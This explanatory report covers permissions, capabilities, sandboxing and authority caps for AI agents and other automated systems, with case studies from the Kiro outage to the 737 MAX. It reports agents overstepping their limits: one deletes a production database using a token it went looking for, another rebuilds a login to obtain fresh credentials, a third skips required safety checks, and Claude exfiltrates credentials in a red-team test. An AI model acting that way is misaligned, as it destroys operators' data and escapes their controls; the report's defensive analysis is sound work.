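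One layer of protection can also weaken another. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which monitors each computer for signs of an attack. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that this software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, because the boundary that confined Claude also blocked the software. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but it acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A customer that relies on such software to detect intruders therefore gets stronger isolation of the agent but loses its usual way of monitoring what happens inside the virtual machine.

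## Permissions: which resources and actions a program is allowed

A permission allows an actor to perform an operation on a resource. For example, permission for a reporting program to read the sales database is separate from permission to delete it. Operators usually grant permissions in bundles by assigning a role, an account or a token, and the bundle often contains more than the job requires.

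### Access lists and capabilities

A table can hold all the permissions in a system, with a row for each actor and a column for each resource. Here is an invented one for a small company:

| Actor | Test database | Production database | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Read, write, delete | Read, write | Read |
| Coding agent | Read, write, delete | Read | None |
| Backup program | None | Read | Read, write |

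An access list is one column of the table, stored with the resource. When a request for the production database arrives, the system identifies the actor and looks for it on the list. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and the operations its holder may perform. A program presents a capability with each request, so the system does not need to identify the program. A program's capabilities make up its row of the table.

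Saltzer and Schroeder compared access lists with capabilities in 1975. An access list shows who can delete the production database, and the owner can withdraw that right by removing a name. But to learn everything the coding agent can do, someone has to search every list in the company. With capabilities, this is easier to find out, and an engineer can give an agent exactly one right for one job. Capabilities are harder to withdraw, because the holder may have passed on copies.

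Many cloud services use API tokens, strings of characters that a program sends with each request. Like a capability, a token works for anyone who has a copy. But some tokens only identify an account, so anyone with a copy can do everything that account is allowed to do.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy, who named the problem in 1988, described a compiler at the computing company Tymshare that could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to write to that file, but the system checked only the compiler's rights.

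Capabilities would have prevented this, because the user would have had to supply a capability for the output file and had none for the billing file.

AI agents are vulnerable deputies because they take instructions in ordinary language and may follow instructions hidden in the data they read. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other national agencies, gives the hypothetical example of an agent that installs software patches and can write anywhere on a company's devices. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because its own permissions allow both. In another of the agencies' examples, an attacker approves payments through a procurement agent, and the audit logs look normal because they record the actions of a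 trusted agent.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. In an August 2026 article, *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal explain that one agent may serve people who can only view systems, people who operate them, and administrators. Their rule is that the agent must never widen the authority of the person it is working for. If the agent can restart servers but the person asking can only view them, then the agent is also limited to viewing them while it handles that request.

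Even if each request is checked this way, a user with few rights could leave a note in the agent's shared memory that later influences an administrator's session. Microsoft therefore also uses the user's role to determine which memory the agent can read or change, and which tools and credentials it can use.

### Applying least privilege

Under least privilege, the operator removes from a program's row every permission its task does not need. Separating test from production is a good start. If the identity an agent uses for testing has no access to production, the agent cannot damage production by mistaking it for the test environment. The Australian agency and its partners recommend giving every agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, which also helps investigators tell its actions from those of other programs.

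Read-only access is a sensible default. Anthropic notes that operators can deploy an agent that only reads a database far more widely than one that writes to production. Its Cowork product can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Even without permission to delete a file, a program that can write to it can usually replace its contents. The software that enforces permissions must also follow symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations, before it checks a path. Otherwise a link inside a permitted folder could give access to files outside it.

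Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with an old copy, and the agencies want credentials to expire when the job ends. Expiry is less useful against an agent that misuses a credential immediately, since it can make thousands of requests in an hour. Expiry also fails if a service decides at start-up what a program may do and remembers the decision, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. The agencies recommend checking every request.

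In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step asked Claude to read the employee's stored Amazon cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on files and network access would have prevented this.

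### One tool call in the Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's first design put the agent's control software, the model's code, the tools and the credentials on one machine. During an early test, the agent's token for the code-hosting service GitHub expired. The agent read the control software's source code, reconstructed the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens to disk. Microsoft rebuilt the system so that code in the sandbox can use a credential but never holds it.

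Suppose the agent has corrected a configuration file and needs to push the change to a branch on GitHub. According to Mehta and Agarwal's article and Microsoft's documentation, the call goes roughly as follows:

1. The model, which runs outside the sandbox, selects the push. The control software sends it as a structured request to the sandbox, a small virtual machine.
2. The sandbox starts a new process for this call. The program git asks for a credential in its usual way and receives a handle, a string that is useless except at a proxy outside the sandbox.
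3. Git sends its request with the handle. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the current call, that the request is going to the approved repository, that the operation is the approved push, and that nobody has used the handle before.
4. The proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived credential and forwards the request to GitHub.
5. The result returns to the model without the credential. The sandbox ends the process, and the handle no longer works.

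The handle is a capability that permits one operation on one resource and can be used only once. A malicious program in the sandbox would gain very little by copying it.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about where the credential goes. In one passage, a separate identity service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process, while in another, the proxy attaches the token and the tool's code never handles it. Customers should ask which is correct, because a malicious library in the tool's process could steal a token but could do little if the process held only a handle. The documentation lists single-use tokens for individual tool calls, but tokens for the agent's own Azure identity last about an hour.

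Neither arrangement protects secrets that arrive as ordinary data. Mehta and Agarwal describe an investigation in which the agent came across a credential in a customer's code, repeated it in its report, and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is testing, so far only internally, a filter that removes such secrets from a tool's output before the model receives it.

### What an allowed destination permits

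A network allow-list often specifies only a destination. In the Cowork theft, the entry for Anthropic's own service did not specify the actor or the operation, so Claude could upload files there with an attacker's key. Anthropic now treats each entry as granting every function available at that address. If a service lets users store files, send messages or fetch web pages, an agent that can reach it may be able to send data out, even if the operator allowed the service for another purpose.

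Anthropic put its filter in the virtual machine because a request's origin could be identified only there. On Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer. The filter also blocks headers that could make the server fetch data from other addresses.

Microsoft's handles are more specific. A handle for one GitHub repository does not work for another repository or for a public page on the same site. The proxy must also reject requests that contain their own credential, or an attacker could repeat the Cowork theft.

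Before Microsoft blocked unlisted destinations, the agent once needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for it, so it sent the image to a free text-recognition service it found on the internet. The image was test data, but it could have been a customer's. A restriction also has to cover every route to a resource. Microsoft found that an action it had blocked in one tool was still possible by another route, and closed the gap.

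### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, an AWS service that customers use to track their cloud spending went down. The *Financial Times* reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make. The newspaper cited four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Kiro had reportedly chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper reported that Amazon's AI tools had operator-level permissions and that nobody else had to review their changes. The Decoder also quotes a senior AWS employee who told the newspaper of at least two outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

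Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. It said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It called the report of a second AWS outage entirely false. Amazon also began requiring peer review for access to production.

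Both accounts describe a role that allowed too much. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have caused the same outage, but the public evidence does not show whether an engineer would have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon's reply does not explain what the role allowed or what Kiro did with it, and the company has not published its internal review. In either case, the operator can remove the role's right to delete a production environment, or require a second person to approve each deletion.

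A similar dispute followed in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that this reference disappeared before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI and that AI did not cause it. It said its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

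### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes reservation software for car-rental companies and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database with a single request. The next day, before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

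The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found mismatched credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's service also accepted it for deleting volumes. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent's instructions prohibited running destructive commands unasked, but the token permitted the deletion.

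When asked why it had acted, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but it is clearer that the deletion succeeded because the token's permissions allowed it.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Railway disputes part of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project or environment within a workspace, and a separate system that gives outside applications more detailed permissions. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make it obvious which token to choose.

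He describes narrower tokens that restrict where a program can act, but none that restrict what it can do there. A token for staging alone would probably have prevented the deletion. A token for managing production domains would need to exclude deletion, because limiting it to the production environment would still allow the program to delete things there. Crane's complaint seems valid on this point.

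An earlier expiry date might have made the old token useless, but a new token with the same permissions would still have been enough, since the agent needed only nine seconds.

Deletions through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while deletions through its API were immediate. Railway staff had explained this in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* to another customer who lost a volume on 13 April. Railway later recovered PocketOS's data and announced the same 48-hour period for API deletions in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). This change makes a mistaken deletion less harmful, but it does not reduce what an account token allows.

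Railway also offers agents a dedicated connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. This connection restricts only the agents that use it, so Abdelwahab's claim that it makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The PocketOS agent found a token on disk and called the API directly.

### Human approval as a permission

A permission can require approval, meaning that the agent may perform an operation only if a person agrees at the time. Claude Code originally worked this way. Users approved 93 per cent of its requests, but most of these may have been harmless, so the rate alone does not show carelessness. It is more worrying that users paid less attention over time, a problem known as approval fatigue.

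With Anthropic's sandbox, users see about 16 permission prompts for every 100 they would see without it. The sandbox limits the harm from most actions, and users no longer have to judge those actions individually. Anthropic gives no figures on whether users judge the remaining prompts more carefully.

Experienced users let Claude Code act without asking for approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Interrupting can work when a long task gradually goes wrong, but it would not have helped PocketOS, where the damage was done in seconds.

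Mehta and Agarwal consider human approval the right safeguard for irreversible actions with serious consequences. They argue that if every meaningful action needs approval, the person is still operating the system "one click at a time". Their agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single incident. Approving each one would remove the benefit of automation, while approving only the plan would leave everything after it unchecked.

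In their account, the agent can read without approval, must wait for approval before changing anything, and cannot delete. They want to let it make more changes without approval, depending on the operation, the target and the evidence for acting. One failure shows why they include evidence. The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check, but the agent remembered a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, so it shut the machine down without finishing the checks. An ordinary permission check would have allowed the shutdown, because the agent had permission for that operation on that machine.

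Microsoft sells this agent and benefits if it needs fewer approvals. Mehta and Agarwal also say that the least settled part of their design is the component that would judge the evidence. Until that component has a track record, their argument supports removing approvals for harmless actions more strongly than for consequential ones.

Approval can also expand what an agent may do. If the Azure agent's own identity lacks permission for an operation, the user can approve it, and the agent then proceeds with the user's credentials. The action stays within the user's authority, but an administrator who approves a request without reading it can override a deliberate limit on the agent.

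An approval also has to come from a person. Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete itself, such as one through a text message or email. A box that asks the user to type "DELETE" offers little protection if the agent can type in it.

### What government agencies ask of operators

The cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the May 2026 guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency. They tell organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. An agent that can change production systems is hard to justify by that standard, yet companies already sell and use such agents.

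For permissions, the agencies ask operators to:

- keep a register of approved agents and refuse any agent or key that is not on it;
- prevent agents from changing their own privileges and from writing to logs;
- use credentials issued for the occasion when an action is privileged or has a high impact;
- require human approval for costly mistakes, such as deleting critical records.

The agencies also insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary. Otherwise an agent could avoid approval by deciding it wasn't needed. But the agencies give outgoing network traffic as an example of an action that may need approval, and for a coding agent this could produce the stream of prompts that wore down Claude Code's users. An operator would do better to allow a few narrow network operations in advance and require approval only for the others.

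Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) counts more than 100 recommendations in the guidance. The law firm notes that they are not legally binding but may influence what regulators expect. The agencies illustrate the risks with invented scenarios and do not measure how well each recommendation works, so an operator cannot tell from the document which ones to adopt first.

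CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, covers industrial control systems such as those in power stations and water treatment plants. These principles are also voluntary. Their most useful advice on permissions is to send data out of the control network to the AI system without giving it a standing connection back in. For example, a model that predicts when a generator needs maintenance can work from exported sensor readings. If the export really is one-way, an attacker who takes over the model cannot use it to send commands to the generator.

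When an AI system takes part in control, the agencies want operators to limit what it can do without a human in the loop. They warn that problems can escalate before staff notice, so approval may come too late in a fast process. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They also want logs to distinguish the AI system from people and ordinary machines, and operators to be able to switch off AI features that vendors build into equipment.

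A person can still act on the AI system's mistakes after the system's access is cut off. An engineer who trusts a false prediction may shut down a healthy generator or keep a failing one running. The agencies therefore recommend training staff to check the AI system's output against other sources, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors.

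## Caps on size, rate and operating conditions

An authority limit caps the size, frequency or duration of a system's actions. If a program has permission to issue refunds, for example, an authority limit determines how much money it may refund. Operators rely on these limits when they cannot withdraw a permission because the job requires it.

### Kinds of cap and their arithmetic

Suppose an online shop lets a program refund customers. The owner could cap:

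- the size of one action, such as $100 per refund;
- the rate, such as 600 refunds an hour (for a machine, this might be degrees or litres per second);
- the total over a period, such as $5,000 a day;
- the conditions of use, such as refunding only goods that the warehouse has received back.

A cap of c per action still permits a total of c × r per hour if the program takes r actions per hour. With a cap of $100 per refund and 600 refunds an hour, the program can pay out $60,000 an hour, or $1.44 million a day, without breaking the cap. If nothing limits r, the cap per action does not limit the total harm. Ten copies of the program can pay out ten times as much, unless they share one count of refunds.

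A cap on the rate gives people time to stop a faulty program before it loses too much. If the program can make at most r payments an hour of at most c dollars each, and people need t hours to notice a fault and stop it, it can pay out up to c × r × t dollars in that time. An owner who can afford to lose $10,000 and needs half an hour to react should keep c × r below $20,000 an hour.

A cap on the total works even if nobody reacts, but its effectiveness depends on how the program measures the time period. With a limit of $5,000 per calendar day, the program can pay out $5,000 just before midnight and another $5,000 just after. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this. Some actions are so harmful that allowing even one is unsafe. A rate limit would not have helped PocketOS, for example, because it lost its production database to a single request.

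### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor had and mounted them higher and farther forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall, this made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS acts when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is high. False activations of MCAS contributed to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

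Boeing first planned to let MCAS move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, Boeing tested a false activation of that size in a simulator in 2012. Boeing rated the hazard "major", meaning a significant loss of safety margin but not a catastrophe. The test moved the stabilizer without simulating a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not get the other warnings such a fault sets off.

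Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabilizer has less effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Anchorage Daily News (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the change moved the stabilizer much further than the original safety assessment had specified. AirlineRatings reports that, because of the "major" rating, Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees in the simulator or look at repeated false activations.

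MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would take 2.2 seconds to reach the original cap of 0.6 degrees and 9.3 seconds to reach the higher cap of 2.5 degrees. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crews took about eight, according to a Seattle Times account relayed in the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*. The original cap would have stopped the stabilizer before either response time had passed. Under the higher cap, the stabilizer moves 0.8 degrees in three seconds and 2.2 degrees in eight, so raising the cap made safety depend on how fast the pilots reacted.

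The stabilizer has a total range of 17.1 degrees, so one activation of 2.5 degrees uses about 15 per cent of it. Most of that range, however, is for raising the nose. When the stabilizer is in line with the fuselage, it can move only 4.2 degrees to lower the nose, less than the 5 degrees that two full activations command. The same newspaper account describes a simulator test in December 2018 in which two activations, with no correction by the pilot, made the control column too heavy to move.

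Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but it reset when they released the switch. If the angle of attack still read high five seconds later, MCAS commanded up to 2.5 degrees more, and this could happen repeatedly. The designers assumed that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft fully to neutral trim. If a pilot took back only one degree each time, the trim would end each cycle up to 1.5 degrees further from neutral. Excluding the time pilots spent making corrections, a cycle lasted about 14 seconds, so MCAS could command roughly 10 degrees of movement a minute.

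MCAS was supposed to act only at a high angle of attack, and this limit on its conditions of use should have prevented this. But MCAS read the angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repair shop had miscalibrated that sensor. As long as its reading stayed high, the condition was met and MCAS could keep activating.

The FAA (2020) describes the redesign in its summary of the aircraft's return to service. Boeing left the size and speed of a single activation alone and changed the other two kinds of limit:

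| Limit | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| One activation | Up to 2.5° | Up to 2.5° |
| Rate | 0.27° per second | 0.27° per second |
| Total | No limit across activations | 2.5° for each period of high angle of attack, and a maximum distance from the starting position |
| Conditions | Flaps up, autopilot off, one sensor reading high | Flaps up, autopilot off, angle rising from low to high, working sensors within 5.5° of each other |

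Pilots' use of the trim switches no longer resets MCAS, which can activate again only after the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold. The original software moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount wherever it already was. As a further safeguard, the new software compares the stabilizer's position with its position at the first activation, and shuts MCAS down for the rest of the flight if the difference reaches a set maximum. Boeing chose that maximum so that pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the control column alone. Given the other changes, the FAA does not expect this limit ever to operate.

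If the electronics detect that one sensor has failed, MCAS keeps running on the other. If that sensor also failed, it could trigger MCAS wrongly. The sensor check cannot remove this risk, but two independent failures on one flight are extremely improbable, and the cap would limit the result to a single activation of at most 2.5 degrees.

### Knight Capital and Rule 15c3-5

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The most detailed account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

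Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. It still contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter capped Power Peg's total by stopping the child orders once they had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

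In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached that server and started Power Peg. It had no counter to stop it, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled.

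The router turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares. It made about 1,500 trades a second, averaging about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of each order would probably have caught nothing. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to the market to have controls that block two kinds of order. One is erroneous orders, including duplicates and orders that exceed set limits on price or size, individually or over a short period. The other is orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. The rule therefore covers caps on single actions as well as on totals. Knight had some controls before orders reached the router, but few that could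 stop the router itself:

| Control | What Knight had | Weakness on 1 August |
|---|---|---|
| Price cap | Limit within 9.5% of the market price | Did not apply to these 212 orders, which arrived before the market opened |
| Check on the router's output | No comparison of orders leaving with orders entering | Nothing stopped child orders for parents already filled |
| Position limit | $2 million on an account that held unmatched trades, among others | No link to the entry of orders |
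| Firm-wide capital threshold | No automatic control | Orders continued whatever the firm's exposure |
| Monitoring | A screen showing positions after each trade | No automatic alerts, no limits displayed, and delays at high volume |
| Incident procedure | None for supervisors | Staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading |

Knight's unwanted positions totalled about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the $2 million limit. They grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so linking the limit to an automatic control would probably have stopped the router within seconds. Senior staff saw positions building up in the account when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where they came from.

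The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the router ran. Knight's first attempt at a repair made matters worse because staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. Between 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

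Knight had reviewed its controls when the rule came into force and concluded that it complied. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 another Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, and the firm fixed that system without looking for similar gaps elsewhere. One trading group already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies that lost too much, so the firm knew how to build the kind of limit it needed. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

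A tight firm-wide cap would have been difficult for Knight, because a broker with a tenth of the market needs room for busy days. A cap on the account for unmatched trades would have been more practical. Knight evidently expected that account to stay small, so stopping the router when the account passed $2 million should seldom have interrupted legitimate business.

### Dose caps in automated insulin delivery

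People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose, but too much can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death. An automated delivery system has a glucose sensor, a pump and a program that adjusts the dose. The program cannot just stop delivering insulin whenever the right dose is uncertain, because too little is also dangerous.

The FDA authorised Control-IQ, an insulin pump program from Tandem Diabetes Care, in December 2019. When it predicts high glucose, the program can give an extra dose of up to 6 units, at most once an hour. These caps alone would allow 144 units a day, well above what most adults with type 1 diabetes use, so the program also has to count the insulin still active from earlier doses, which keep working for several hours.

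A hypothetical patient has a glucose of 250 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and a target of 110, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 35. The patient needs (250 − 110)/35 = 4 units. An hour later, a fifth of that dose has acted and glucose is 222. A controller that did not count earlier doses would calculate (222 − 110)/35 = 3.2 units and give them. Together the two doses would lower glucose by about 252 mg/dL, more than the starting level, although neither dose exceeds the 6-unit cap. A controller that counts active insulin subtracts the 3.2 units of the first dose that have yet to act and gives nothing.

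This count is also incomplete if the patient injects insulin with a pen and does not record it, and the controller may then give too much.

A fixed cap also affects people differently. Six units would lower this patient's glucose by 210 mg/dL. In a small child, one unit might lower it by 150, so even two units could be dangerous. The dose therefore has to depend on the patient's insulin sensitivity as well as the cap. Boeing faced a similar problem with the stabilizer, which has more effect at high speed, so MCAS moves it less at those speeds.

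Too tight a cap harms the patient in the opposite way, by leaving them short of insulin. Under a cap of one unit an hour, someone with a glucose of 320 who needs 6 units would wait five hours for the last one, even if they ate nothing in the meantime. A serious shortage can lead to ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can kill. Patients can usually give themselves a larger dose by hand, but not while they are asleep.

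The FDA's rules for this class of controller, created when it authorised Control-IQ, set no single maximum dose. The manufacturer must identify the hazards, show that a control covers each one, and validate those controls in the finished device. It must also supply clinical data, specify which sensors and pumps the controller can work with, and show that treatment remains safe if the devices lose contact. A companion rule for pumps requires the labelling to state the minimum and maximum doses and delivery rates. The manufacturer chooses the cap, which seems sensible given how much patients differ, but patients cannot learn what it is from the FDA's authorisation alone.

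### Waymo and California's freeways

An operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which an automated system is meant to work. It is the main limit on a driverless car's conditions of use, and the operator or a regulator can narrow it without changing how the car drives.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the driverless cars of Waymo, a sister company of Google, from the state's freeways. The restriction covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Two incidents led to the ban, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a section of US Route 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. The next day, another Waymo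 car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It kept its service on ordinary streets and continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The company said the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries and called the episodes "largely isolated".

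Waymo's history with freeway closures makes that description hard to accept. It had already paused freeway trips in May and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in which cars drove past signs closing ramps at freeway construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. It began restoring the trips in Phoenix on 29 July, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported. Just over three months later, three cars entered the closure on Route 101. The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited recurring incursions despite Waymo's corrective actions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo also points to its low crash rates, but crash rates do not measure whether its cars can recognise a closed road.

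### How a car recognises that it has left its permitted conditions

Some boundaries are easy to check. Software can use a car's position and a map to determine whether the road ahead is a freeway, so Waymo can comply with California's ban by changing which routes its software may use.

For other boundaries, the car can rely on messages. Under new rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, officials can declare a temporary zone around an incident, which driverless cars must not enter and must leave if they are already inside. An operator can also take its whole fleet off the road, so that no car has to estimate how deep floodwater is. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas in May 2026 because of extreme weather, after some of its cars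 had driven into flooded areas.

Construction zones are harder, because crews move cones and signs and a map may be out of date within the hour. The car then has to recognise the boundary with its own sensors, and software that misses a closure sign while driving will probably also miss it when checking whether the car is still within its domain. MCAS had the same weakness, since the faulty sensor that triggered it also provided the only evidence that it was allowed to act. A check on operating conditions is much more useful if it draws on a separate source of information, such as a second sensor or a live feed of road closures from the highway authority.

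The car must also recognise the boundary before crossing it. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour (29 metres per second) needs about 140 metres to stop if it brakes at a moderate 3 metres per second squared. If it does not recognise a road closure until it is 100 metres away, it must brake harder, swerve or enter the closed section. Once the car recognises a boundary, it must safely stop or leave the road, which may require switching to another controller.

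California's ban keeps Waymo's cars off freeways altogether. The cars can reliably recognise a freeway, though they could not reliably recognise a work zone, and a car that never enters a freeway cannot drive into a work zone on one. Nobody had objected to the cars using freeways that were clear of construction, but passengers lose those trips too. The ban does not cover construction on city streets, where traffic is slower. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it reopens the freeways, and it has given no date.

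### Choosing the limit

A tighter limit catches more faults but also interrupts more normal work. The 737 MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors sit on opposite sides of the fuselage, so their readings differ slightly even when both work. According to the FAA, Boeing set the permitted difference at 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for brief aerodynamic effects. MCAS shuts down when the readings differ by more than this for a specified time. The limit would have caught the fault on the Lion Air aircraft, where the readings differed by at least 10 degrees. KNKT found that the fault also met the conditions for a separate warning, which requires a difference that large for ten seconds, but the warning did not appear because the airline had not bought an optional display.

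False alarms add up when a system acts often. If a limit wrongly blocks one normal action in 10,000 and the system takes 100,000 actions a day, it will block ten normal actions daily. If a real fault occurs once a year, staff will see about 3,650 false alarms for each real one and may well start to dismiss the alarms, as Claude Code's users did with approval requests.

The number of false alarms worth accepting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let H be the harm from missing a real fault, C the harm from an unnecessary intervention, and p the probability that a fault is present. The average harm is (1 − p)C from intervening and pH from doing nothing, so intervening is better when p is greater than C/(C + H). If missing a fault is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should intervene when the probability of a fault is above one in a thousand. If the two are equally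 harmful, it should intervene only when a fault is more likely than not.

The consequences of intervening vary a great deal. A broker that stops a router loses some business. An aircraft can still fly without MCAS, so shutting MCAS down after a sensor disagreement does little harm. Stopping insulin does little harm for a few minutes but is dangerous for a day, so a single threshold for all interruptions would be a poor design. Engineers seldom know p or H accurately for rare faults, so the formula is more useful for comparing designs than for calculating an exact threshold.

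### Who may override a limit

Pilots must be able to override MCAS, and on both versions they can do so with the trim switches or by using the cut-out switches to cut power to the stabilizer's motor. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew had the same fault, used the cut-out switches and landed safely. On earlier 737s, pilots could also stop the stabilizer from pushing the nose down by pulling back on the control column, which is their most natural reaction. MCAS has to push the nose down while the pilot is pulling back, so Boeing's original design disabled this override while MCAS was active.

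After the crashes, the FAA required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system. This is a good rule for other fast systems too, because people can override a limit that is too strict if they have time to think, but they can't reliably make up for a missing limit when harm occurs within seconds.

Knight had the opposite problem. Its staff could disconnect the router but had no clear guidance on when to do so. Each minute they spent looking for the cause lost money, but stopping a major broker's trading on a suspicion would also have been a serious decision. An operator can make that decision easier by stating in advance who may stop the system and at what level of loss, and by not punishing people who stop it unnecessarily.

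Loosening a limit deserves more caution than tightening one, because a mistaken stop is usually easier to repair than a mistaken action. A prolonged stop in insulin delivery is an exception. If someone raises a limit, the change should expire, and it should not restart the count of what the system has already done, which is what happened with MCAS when pilots used their trim switches. The system should not be able to raise its own limits. Under the freeway restriction, for example, Waymo could extend the pause to other states on its own initiative, but only the DMV can let its driverless cars back onto California's freeways.

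## Checking instructions before they run

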